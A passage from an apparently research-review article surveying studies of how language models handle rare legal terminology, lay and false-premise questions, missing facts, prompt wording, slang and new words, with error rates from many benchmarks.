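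The researchers sorted all 6,529 contract questions into five bands by risk and gave GPT-5.6 Terra 300 questions from each. It got 1.0% wrong in the lowest-risk band and 52.3% wrong in the highest. The two highest-risk bands held 23% of the questions but about 66% of the estimated errors, so someone with time to review only a quarter of the questions could find most of the errors by checking those two bands.

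The method works because different models get many of the same questions wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 29%.

The risk score can't be used to warn users that an answer is wrong, because calculating it requires the right answer. Replacing it with the small model's uncertainty, which needs no reference answer, lowered the AUROC on redefined familiar words to about 0.54.

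Wu and Xiao also caution that the score tracks general difficulty. It ranked errors well even on familiar words with their usual meaning, scoring 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra, though these figures rest on only 21 and 6 errors. A high score therefore means that a question is probably hard, but doesn't show that a special meaning is the cause. To test for that, a tester has to ask the question with and without the definition.

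A term's frequency in the source text predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.63. This is evidence against explaining the errors by rarity alone.

### Do rare words fail because models split them up?

One popular theory is that models misunderstand rare words because they split those words into several tokens. Nguyen and Nguyen give an example from BERT, a Google model released in 2018. BERT had one token for "intervention" but split "contravention" into contra-vent-ion and "reconvention" into rec-on-vent-ion. Its vocabulary also lacked "rescission", "tort" and "demurrer".

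BERTLaw is a version of BERT with a vocabulary drawn from legal text, trained on 8.2 million sentences from American cases. On yes-or-no questions from the Japanese bar exam, translated into English, BERT got 56% right and BERTLaw 72%. The test had only 112 questions, so the difference is 18 answers, and on a larger validation set the gap was about 4 points. BERTLaw differed from BERT in both vocabulary and training text, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

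A second experiment from 2021, reported by Zheng, Guha and colleagues in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, comes closer to separating the two. They created CaseHOLD, a test of more than 53,000 questions. Each question shows a passage from a court decision with a case's holding removed, and the model has to choose the right holding from five. They trained one version of BERT on legal text but kept its original vocabulary, and trained another from scratch on legal text with a legal vocabulary.

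Belew (2025) reran the comparison in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, ordinary BERT scored 0.620. Training on legal text with the original vocabulary raised this to 0.681, and the version with a legal vocabulary scored 0.687. Most of the gain therefore came without changing how the model split words. The remaining 0.006 may not come from the vocabulary either, because the legal-vocabulary version was also trained only on legal text.

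Belew attributes most of the differences between the models to their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Tokenizers may well affect which individual questions each model gets right, but legal training seems to explain the overall scores better.

A newer comparison uses Turkish, which builds long words by adding endings and so gives a tokenizer many places to split them. In *HukukBERT*, Öztürk, Türkoğlu and Buz-Yalug (2026) built a legal model with its own tokenizer and compared it with six others on 750 passages, each with one legal term blanked out. All seven are small models that fill in blanks and cannot hold a conversation.

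| Model | Legal model? | Tokens per line of legal text | Blanks filled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HukukBERT | Yes | 4.82 | 84.4% |
| BERTurk-128k | No | 5.16 | 71.9% |
| Mursit-Large | Yes | 5.26 | 78.8% |
| BERTurk-Legal | Yes | 5.67 | 75.5% |
| BERTurk | No | 6.42 | 63.7% |
| turkish-large-bert | No | 6.42 | 61.6% |
| TabiBERT | No | 7.38 | 68.1% |

Familiarity with legal text fits the results better than word splitting does, though splitting may have some effect. Accuracy does not fall steadily down the table, as it would if splitting were the main problem. The three legal models score highest, although BERTurk-128k splits words less than two of them. TabiBERT splits words the most but still beats two other models. Öztürk and colleagues leave a separate test of the tokenizer to future work.

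In another of their examples, an everyday word displaces a legal one. The passage calls for the name of the property that passes as a whole to a dead person's heirs. The legal term is *tereke* (estate), but all four general models preferred *miras*, the ordinary word for inheritance.

BERTurk-Legal's top prediction was *terek*, which looks like the first piece of *tereke*, but the researchers marked it as a failure. A model that splits a word into two tokens can't fit it into a single-token blank, even if it has learned which word belongs there. A blank-filling test can therefore make splitting look more harmful than it would be in ordinary use.

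The best evidence against the theory that token count determines difficulty comes from old books. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (Levchenko, 2026) compares 17th-century Italian and 18th-century Russian texts with modernised versions of the same sentences. The old Italian needed 27.5% more tokens than the modern version, and the old Russian 25% to 36% more, depending on the tokenizer. If the theory were right, the old Italian and the old Russian should have been about equally hard.

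She measured difficulty with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If every *p* is 1/50, the perplexity is 50, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the old Italian had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of the modern version, while the old Russian had only 1.25 times that of its modern version.

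Two further results show that token count and difficulty can change independently within Italian. Most of the extra tokens came from the long *s*, an obsolete letter that looks like an *f*. In the hardest of the five books, replacing it with an ordinary *s* while keeping the old vocabulary and grammar raised perplexity from 175 to 194. In another test, Levchenko left the text unchanged but added a short note giving its language and period, which lowered perplexity by 58% on average.

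These results make token counts a poor way to predict which legal words a model will misinterpret. Words like "Trademarks" and "Term" are common enough that a modern tokenizer is unlikely to split them much, yet they still cause errors. The evidence is indirect, though, because old spelling differs from legal jargon and perplexity doesn't measure factual accuracy. A model can assign low probability to a sentence it interprets correctly. Averaging over tokens also makes heavily split text look easier, because the last pieces of a word are easy to predict from the first ones.

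### A shortage of direct tests

The simplest way to study rare legal words would be to ask current models what the words mean and how they apply to a set of facts, but few published tests seem to do this. LegalBench, a widely used benchmark, has 162 tasks covering skills such as spotting legal issues and interpreting statutes, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a task that asks whether a sentence from a court opinion defines a term. A model could do well on this task by noticing phrases such as "is defined as", without knowing the term.

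*Building from Scratch* (2025) compares nine models on extracting legal terms and matching them across languages, and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 highest. Language models did the grading. Finding a term's equivalent in another language is also a different skill from applying the term to a dispute.

Researchers thus appear to have tested models much less on rare legal vocabulary than on knowledge of court cases, and there is no good estimate of how often a 2026 model misunderstands "rescission" or a real Latin maxim. GPT-6 Astra's 12.7% error rate on invented words doesn't provide one, because a model can't learn an invented word in training, whereas law books explain "rescission" at length. Jung and Gonen's fake legal terms have the same limitation.

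## The same legal question asked by lawyers, officials and lay people

When a lawyer and a client ask about the same dispute, the lawyer will probably use technical terms, mention the facts that decide the case and have a rough idea of what the law says. The client may use everyday words, leave out a crucial fact, make typing errors or start from a mistaken belief about the law. Any of these could lead a model to a wrong answer, so finding more errors on lay people's questions does not by itself show that their wording caused the errors.

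Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared answers to the kinds of question that legal experts, public officials and citizens might ask. They used 317 questions from an existing benchmark, 149 in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. They tested eight RAG systems, combining each of two search methods with each of four models. One search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. The other, E5, turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so it can match a passage to a question even if they share few words. The models were GPT-5, from August 2025, and the older GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

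### Flawed claims and flawed answers

Das and colleagues split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or simply did not support it, and calculated two rates:

- claim-level rate = hallucinated claims / all claims
- answer-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated claim / all answers

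Suppose a system gives ten answers of ten claims each, and five of the 100 claims are hallucinated. The claim-level rate is 5%. If all five are in one answer, the answer-level rate is 10%, but if they are in five different answers, it is 50%.

Longer answers have more chances to contain an error. On GDPR questions, BM25 with GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer, and E5 with Mixtral averaged 6.0. GPT-5's claim-level error rate was much lower (1.5% against 4.7%), but the answer-level error rates were almost the same, at 20.1% and 21.5%.

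An unsupported claim may still be true, so the strict versions of both rates count only claims that the evidence contradicts. If the evidence gives 16 as the age at which a child can consent to data processing, an answer of 14 contradicts it. A claim that regulators publish guidance for parents is unsupported if the evidence doesn't mention such guidance.

A strict rate should therefore never be higher than the ordinary one, yet several are. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the ordinary answer-level rate is 8.3% and the strict rate is 16.6%. The two figures can't come from the same judgments about the claims, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure how many claims were merely unsupported.

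These are the ordinary answer-level rates. The last two columns cover another 142 questions, half on each body of law, which a legal expert wrote by hand to check the results. Das and colleagues did not run the Mixtral systems on these questions.

| System | GDPR | Civil code | Expert-written, GDPR | Expert-written, civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
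| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1% | 41.1% | – | – |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5% | 13.7% | – | – |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

BM25 with GPT-5 did best overall on the benchmark. The worst systems had at least one flawed claim in nearly half of their answers. Most flawed answers contained only one such claim, but one GPT-5 answer contained nine.

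Llama 3.1 did badly on both sets of questions, which supports Das and colleagues' claim that the expert-written questions confirm the main trends. But BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on the civil code, and E5 with GPT-4 became the best system. A ranking of systems on one set of legal questions may not hold for another, even on the same law.

### Experts, officials and citizens

Das and colleagues tested eight systems on two bodies of law, using questions from legal experts, officials and citizens. In 12 of the 16 combinations of system and body of law, citizens' questions had the lowest answer-level hallucination rate of the three groups. Experts' questions had a lower rate than officials' in nine of the 16, close to an even split. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations than those from officials or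 citizens.

The civil code results include large differences in both directions:

| System | Experts (104 questions) | Officials (29) | Citizens (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 11.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 31.1% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 | 26.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.0% | 22.9% |

The very high rates for BM25 with Llama 3.1 may come from a search problem. BM25 searches for words that the question and the code share, so it may have fetched the wrong articles for the officials' and citizens' questions. Llama 3.1 did much better on the same questions with E5. GPT-5, the stronger model, rarely went wrong on them even with BM25, despite any search failures.

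The groups differ in what they ask as well as in how they ask it. One citizen's question is about the minimum age for a child's consent, which has a short answer. One expert's question is about the conditions for sending personal data to a country without adequate safeguards, which takes a long answer with more chances for error. The citizen's question is also in polished English that few parents would use, referring to consent being "considered valid for the processing of personal data".

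The results therefore provide very little evidence about lay wording. Testing its effect would require matched questions, such as the one about children's consent worded as a lawyer, an official and a parent would each ask it.

### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers often use research tools that search a large legal database before generating an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The companies that sell them had claimed that RAG avoided or nearly eliminated hallucinations.

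The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions based on the results. They graded every response by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the responses and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. A correct statement about same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct statements without a citation counted as incomplete.

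Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than one in six responses, and Westlaw's tool did so in one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI was accurate 65% of the time, Westlaw's tool about 41% and Ask Practical Law AI 19%.

Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, which kept its hallucination rate down, but about half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. The tools have surely changed since 2024, so these rates don't describe what lawyers use now.

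Some errors involved legal terms that look alike. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" when asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. In another answer, it confused the "equity clean-up doctrine" with the "clean hands" doctrine. A search step can make a vocabulary error worse by supplying a real source on the wrong subject.

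Poor search was a factor in 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one case it attributed to the court a company's announcement about its users' rights.

### Questions based on a mistake

Only 13 of the 317 benchmark questions had a false premise, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code. One asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR contains no such requirement.

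BM25 with Mixtral gave flawed answers to all five civil code questions, while BM25 with GPT-5 gave no flawed answers to the five civil code and eight GDPR questions. With so few questions, a single answer changes the rate of flawed answers by 20 percentage points on the civil code and 12.5 on the GDPR. On the GDPR, six of the eight systems did better on false-premise questions than on general research questions.

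The expert-written set is more informative because it has 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. In ten of the 12 comparisons, systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the answer-level rate rose from 15.6% to 30.8%.

Magesh and colleagues found the reverse in 2024. The tools they tested were more accurate on the 22 false-premise questions than on any other kind, and agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated on these questions, but mainly because it refused to answer most of them.

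GPT-4 also corrected many of the false premises from memory, so access to legal documents can't be the whole explanation. But in the test by Dahl and colleagues, GPT-4 usually described a dissent that no judge had written. The kind of false premise may matter more than access to documents. One of the 2024 questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. That premise is much easier to doubt than a claim that a particular judge dissented.

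The tools could still fail when a question contained a plausible but false premise. In a trial before the main study, Magesh and colleagues asked one of them, Ask Practical Law AI, why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but the tool replied that she dissented because of her views on imported copies of copyrighted works.

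### Typos and irrelevant details

People who represent themselves in court often write long accounts with spelling mistakes and details that don't matter legally. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports a small test of whether this kind of writing makes models less accurate. The test used 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, and three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

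The first test added a typo to every fourth, third or second word. Each typo was a deleted letter, two swapped letters or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, so "legal" might become "lgal", "elgal" or "lehal". Accuracy generally fell for all three models, though more frequent typos did not always lower it further. The models' ranking by accuracy also changed.

In the second test they added sentences describing beautiful scenery. One version put 10 or 30 of these before the question and the same number after it. Another put two between each sentence of the question and between the answer options. Accuracy again tended to fall. The researchers expect irrelevant facts about the dispute itself to lower accuracy more, since a model can easily recognise that scenery is irrelevant.

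These results are only a rough guide. The test had 100 questions, so each answer changes the score by one percentage point, and the models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. Few people make a typo in every second word, as the test did. The typos could also damage essential words such as "not", which might leave a model without the information it needed to answer.

Neither test replaced legal terms with everyday ones, so the paper's assumption about lay terminology remains untested.

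### Missing facts

Leaving out an important fact is a different problem from describing it in unusual words. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often people leave out important facts. Eight law students and eight students with no legal background each read about 50 Chinese civil cases, with two minutes per case. They then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant, describing the dispute from the plaintiff's side and asking whether the claims would succeed.

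Two legal experts had picked out two details in each case that were needed to predict the outcome. The law students included 86.6% of these details and the others 68.1%. Both details appeared in 79% of the law students' messages but only 56% of the others'. The messages were of similar length, so the difference came mostly from the law students choosing better what to include.

The gap might be different in real life. People know their own disputes far better than a case they have read about for two minutes, but they may also be upset, or reluctant to mention facts that hurt their case. Even the law students left out at least one key detail in about a fifth of their messages.

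Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, three models from 2026. The models predicted the verdict anyway in 34% to 41% of their responses. Only 4% to 7% of responses included an explicit statement that more information was needed. Another 27% to 35% contained general advice on how the outcome would depend on the missing facts. Such advice is often reasonable, so the models failed less often than the 4% to 7% figure suggests.

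In one message, a farmer said that a neighbour had taken 500 bundles of his cornstalks after a quarrel over sheep. He mentioned that they had both signed a document to settle the quarrel, but did not give its terms. If the terms entitled the neighbour to the cornstalks, the farmer would probably have no claim. Kimi-K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely sue her" for the loss.

In the main *LexPilot* test, a language model wrote two conversations between a lay client and a lawyer for each of 432 real judgments, one with the decisive facts and one without, and experts corrected both. Ten models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. Since both conversations use lay language, any difference in scores between the two versions should mostly reflect the missing facts.

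The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than a smaller error does. In the middle column, the model could question a client, played by another model, for up to three rounds before making its prediction.

| Model | Facts missing | Facts missing, questions allowed | All facts given |
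|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions recovered between 26% and 40% of the loss for these three models. But in a separate test, all three predicted worse when their questions failed to bring out the decisive facts than when they asked nothing.

Predicting a verdict is harder than stating a legal rule, so these scores don't measure factual accuracy. They show that models released in 2026 still have trouble when facts are missing. Better knowledge of legal vocabulary would not solve this, because no model can work out from the farmer's message what he signed. A test that compares a complete question in legal English with an incomplete one in slang will make errors caused by missing facts look like errors caused by slang.

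### One question in nine forms

The form of a question can change a model's answer even when the facts and vocabulary stay the same. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* because some American judges and scholars have proposed using language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal texts. In a case about an in-ground trampoline, one federal judge had asked models what "landscaping" ordinarily means.

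The researchers used 138 short scenarios about insurance. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages his GPS device. For each scenario, they asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss, using nine different wordings. The simplest was "yes or no?" Others reversed the order of the options, asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement that he was not covered.

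Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine forms. This count overstates how erratic the models usually were. Seven of the 15 were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and some of the forms contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all nine forms in just five of the 138 scenarios, but in at least seven forms in 125 of them. The study included no model from 2025 or 2026.

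A large instruction-trained version of Llama was far less stable. When the researchers asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was, the share of scenarios in which its answer meant he was covered changed by 46 percentage points.

A model can give consistent answers that are factually wrong. If a question has one correct answer and a model answers "covered" to seven forms of it and "not covered" to two, at least two of its answers are wrong. But a model that answers "covered" to all nine could be wrong every time, as with the stable errors on redefined words.

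Three of the models each gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the simple yes-or-no question, which suggests that the scenario's details made no difference. Such a model can still appear to do fairly well. In 84 of the scenarios, most people said "covered", so a model that always said "covered" would match the majority 61% of the time.

Purushothama and colleagues wanted to find out how ordinary speakers understand a word, so they compared the models with about 30 people per scenario and did not treat any verdict as correct. GPT-4 came closest. Its answers to the simple form predicted the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers had fitted the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" to the human responses. But in one scenario, where a cracked bathtub leaked an artist's paint through her floor, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage under a policy for escaped water,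 while only 17% of people thought the policy applied.

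## Slang definitions with and without context

Some slang words, such as "afab" ("assigned female at birth"), rarely appear outside slang. Others are common words with an additional meaning, such as "tea" for gossip. A model that has never learned "afab" lacks the knowledge to define it. But a model that defines "tea" as a drink may have learned the slang sense and only lack the context showing that the person meant it.

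Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested both kinds of word with Slang-Q, a set of English sentences containing queer slang. When they gave models a term without context, about a quarter of the graded definitions were wrong. The number of those errors that came from missing knowledge is much less clear.

### How Slang-Q works

Denitto and Savoldi listed 118 terms from earlier research, Wikipedia, Wiktionary and community glossaries, and paired each with a reference definition. They then searched for the terms in 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, where anyone can post a slang expression with a definition and an example. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) had collected these entries for *SLANG*, an earlier test of new expressions.

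The search found 3,184 sentences. Denitto and Savoldi rejected 1,833 of them (58%) because the term had an unrelated meaning, and another 327 because they were harmful or vulgar. That left 1,024 sentences covering 77 of the 118 terms.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to define each term in one to three sentences. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. Two of the four prompts addressed the model as a "language expert". The other two addressed it as a "queer internet slang expert" and called the term queer slang. In each pair, one prompt gave the term alone and the other included its example sentence.

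Two automatic metrics measured how closely the answers matched the reference definitions. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it also gives credit for synonyms. Average scores differed little across models and prompts, ranging from 0.14 to 0.18 for ROUGE-L and from 0.85 to 0.86 for BERTScore.

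The paper also reports "human" scores of 0.48 and 0.91, which come from comparing each reference definition with two rewordings of it by GPT-5.5. They therefore show how a close paraphrase scores, not how well people define slang.

Grading by hand revealed much larger differences. Denitto and Savoldi graded 200 definitions, 50 for each of two models under the two most contrasting prompts:

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
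|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term alone, neutral framing | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Example sentence, slang framing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term alone, neutral framing | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Example sentence, slang framing | 90% | 10% | 0% |

With context, Claude's share of correct definitions rose by 30 percentage points and Llama's by 26, but their average BERTScores rose by only 0.01. BERTScore is therefore a poor way to detect wrong definitions. The hand-graded sample is small, though. Each definition is worth 2 percentage points, so Claude's lead on terms without context is only three answers, and a model with a true error rate of 5% could still get 50 out of 50.

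### Picking another sense or not knowing the word

Some of the bare-term errors were good definitions of the wrong sense. Claude defined "ace" in terms of success and skill, and missed its use for someone on the asexual spectrum. It defined "fruity" as tasting of fruit or as describing a voice. A person might well have given the same answers, because the prompt didn't identify either word as slang and included an instruction to list several meanings only if they were common in similar contexts.

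Such answers can be reasonable. Even in a slang dictionary, most sentences containing a listed term used it in another sense and were rejected.

Other errors do look like missing knowledge. Llama 4 invented an unrelated meaning for "afab", which has no everyday sense to default to. Claude connected "enbian" with queer identity but gave it a false Chinese origin. Even with an example sentence, Llama 4 explained "twimbo" as a blend of "twink" and "bear" instead of "twink" and "bimbo".

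The paper doesn't count how many errors were of each sort, and the counts can't be worked out from the improvement with context, because an example sentence can show which sense of a word is meant but can also teach the model a word it has never seen. For example, neither model could define "lesbotorium" without context, but both worked out its meaning from a sentence. Claude's perfect score with context therefore doesn't show that it already knew the terms it had got wrong.

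The prompt with the slang framing but no example is better for separating the two causes, because "queer slang" points to the right sense of "ace" without explaining it. Denitto and Savoldi scored its outputs only automatically. Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised ROUGE-L from 0.16 to 0.18 for Claude and from 0.14 to 0.17 for Llama 4, at least as much as the framing and example did together. This suggests that ambiguity caused many of the errors. But the framed prompt also included a sample definition of a queer slang term, so the scores may have risen because the models copied its style.

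With hand grading, a tester could learn more by asking about each word in three ways:

- If the model fails on the bare word but succeeds when told that it is slang, it probably knew the sense and chose another.
- If it succeeds only with an example sentence, it probably worked out the meaning from the sentence.
- If it fails even with a clear example, it neither knew the meaning nor managed to infer it.

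A multiple-choice test can make knowledge of a slang sense look better than it is. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 850 Chinese words that have acquired a new sense. One is *yangyu*, literally "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 defined 55% of these words correctly. But when given four sentences containing the word, only one of which used the new sense, it picked the one with the new sense 96% of the time.

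A model can find the odd sentence out without having learned what the word means there. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, defined only 19% of the words correctly but picked the right sentence 91% of the time. GPT-5.1's results therefore don't show that it had learned nearly all the new senses and often failed to recall them.

A model has to recognize that a word is slang before it can choose a slang sense. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on film subtitles, with pairs such as "that jacket is blazing" and "that jacket is excellent". In the results, which are now mostly of historical interest, GPT-4 could usually tell whether a sentence contained slang (F1 score of 0.84). It was worse at identifying the slang word (0.64), partly because the GPT models had trouble with the required answer format. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same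 kind of subtitles, scored 0.84 and 0.71 on the two tasks.

Testers can reduce the confusion by reporting results for ambiguous words separately. *SlangDIT* (2025), a benchmark for translating slang, puts slang terms with several meanings in their own hard test set. A test built from model-written slang would probably contain too few existing words reused as slang, such as "tea". *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 mostly coined new words when free to choose, whereas a dictionary of human slang had a more even mix of new and reused words.

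### Words newer than the model

Slang changes quickly, and a model can't have learned words that first appeared after its cutoff, the date its training text ends. This probably matters little for Slang-Q, because its sentences come from entries collected in 2024 and many of its terms are decades old.

*NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that became popular around 2020–2023. One is "angel shot", a code for telling a bartender that a customer is in danger. A model confidently described it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, which could be a dangerous mistake.

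For *SLANG*, Mei and colleagues wanted phrases that GPT-4 could not have learned, so they took 7,220 recent ones from Urban Dictionary and removed those that were unpopular, offensive or already familiar to GPT-4, which left 408. They gave GPT-4 an example of each phrase in use and passed its explanation if an automatic score of similarity to the reference exceeded 0.7. GPT-4 passed 47% of the time when it answered directly and 79% when it reasoned step by step. Their own method, which also has the model interpret altered versions of the example, raised this to 88%. Because the score measures similarity, some of the gain may come from wording closer to the reference.

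The best current evidence is in Korean. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words and phrases, found the earliest use they could of each, and compared the dates with the cutoffs of 21 models. About half of the colloquial ones are blends or abbreviations, such as *gapbunssa* ("sudden awkward silence"), which keeps one syllable from each of three words. These are the average scores of the 13 proprietary models, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol:

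| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define it with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose it from four options to fill a blank | 91.1% | 83.3% |

The models could define nearly three times as many of the newer words when given a single sentence of context, but they still couldn't define more than two-thirds of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than average, defining 19.5% of the newer words without context and 41.5% with a sentence. Some of the words a model could define without context may have been in use before its training cutoff, because each word's date is only that of the earliest use the researchers found.

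Kim and colleagues also looked more closely at five models and found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. This is probably because people had not yet written much about them. A model's knowledge of slang is therefore less current than its published cutoff suggests. Access to web search narrowed the gap between old and new words but did not close it.

*KoAGE* counts "don't know" as a wrong answer, so its scores don't show how often models made up a meaning.

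Results differ on whether new senses of old words are harder for models to define than new words. In *NEO-BENCH*, models defined old words with new senses correctly least often because they tended to give the usual meaning. In *CNeo-Bench*, GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of the new senses but only 49% of the new words. *KoAGE* leaves out new senses because they are difficult to date.

### Test items from public dictionaries

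A public dictionary is a convenient source of slang, but its entries may also be in a model's training text, a problem called contamination. A model may do well on a contaminated test by recalling entries, even if it cannot interpret slang it has not seen before.

Denitto and Savoldi used a quiz to test whether the models had memorised sentences from Slang-Q. They had GPT-5.5 write lightly altered versions of 100 sentences and asked the models to pick out the originals. After correcting for each model's preference for particular answer positions, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had memorised 57–62% of the data, the two Llama models 11–17% and Qwen3 0%. Claude's figure may be somewhat inflated, since a capable model could recognise the originals by their rougher style.

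A model that has memorised an example sentence from Urban Dictionary has probably seen the definition too, because an entry normally prints them together. However, remembering a sentence doesn't guarantee being able to define the slang in it, and the reference definitions in Slang-Q come from other sources. Claude did no better overall than Qwen3 on the automatic metrics, but this is weak evidence that contamination made no difference, because those metrics also missed most of the improvement found by hand grading.

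A model that learned a word from a dictionary can still tell people what it means, but its score may not predict how it will handle slang that no dictionary has recorded. *CNeo-Bench* has the same problem, because about half of its 4,759 items come from two public wikis.

One solution is to invent new meanings, which a model can't have memorised. Mei and colleagues also made a version of their test that kept each phrase but gave it an invented meaning and a matching example, so the model had to work out the meaning from the example. GPT-4's pass rate with step-by-step reasoning fell from 79% to 63%. Some of the drop may be because GPT-4 had memorised the real meanings, but the invented ones may also have been harder to guess, since a real slang phrase often hints at its meaning.

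Sun and colleagues point out that dictionary examples are written to convey what a word means, so they can make slang easier to define even for a model that hasn't memorized them. In Slang-Q's example for "closeted", the speaker calls himself a "deeply closeted gay man" and says that people don't know this about him, which comes close to defining the word. People asking real questions rarely give such clues, so Claude's 100% with context probably overstates how well it would do in ordinary use.

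### From defining slang to answering questions

Defining a slang word is a different task from answering a factual question that contains it. In the slang question about a broken contract in England, a model that could not define "stiffed" might still answer correctly, because "contract" and "court" make the problem fairly clear. In *KoAGE*, when models had failed to define a word, they still chose it correctly to fill a blank 86% of the time.

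A model may also know a word and still handle it badly in a sentence. Zheng, Ritter and Xu tested GPT-4's knowledge of 100 new words with three tasks, and it passed all three for 64 of the words. When it translated sentences containing those 64 words into Chinese, only 53% of the translations were good. Definition scores therefore don't reliably predict how well a model will answer questions in slang.

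The same study comes closest to a matched comparison. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems produced good translations of 34–47% of the 100 sentences with a new word, and of 67–73% when the researchers replaced that word with a common one. The replacements fitted the sentences but were not exact synonyms, so the two versions differed in meaning. Translation also requires finding a Chinese equivalent for the new word, which a model answering in English would not need to do.

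None of these studies compares models' answers to the same factual question in slang and in plain English. Wu and Xiao's questions, based on Reddit glossaries, come closer because answering them requires applying a community's terms, but they have no plain-English versions, and many may lack a single right answer. There is therefore no good estimate of how much accuracy a current model loses when someone asks about a contract, a medicine or a tax deadline in slang.

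## Dialect grammar in otherwise identical questions

A speaker of Appalachian English might ask "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?" where standard American English has "are there". The words are ordinary and the answer is the same. Dialects also have their own vocabulary, which can cause the same problems as slang, but a researcher can change a question's grammar without changing its vocabulary. Programs can do this for thousands of questions, so there are far more matched questions for dialect than for slang.

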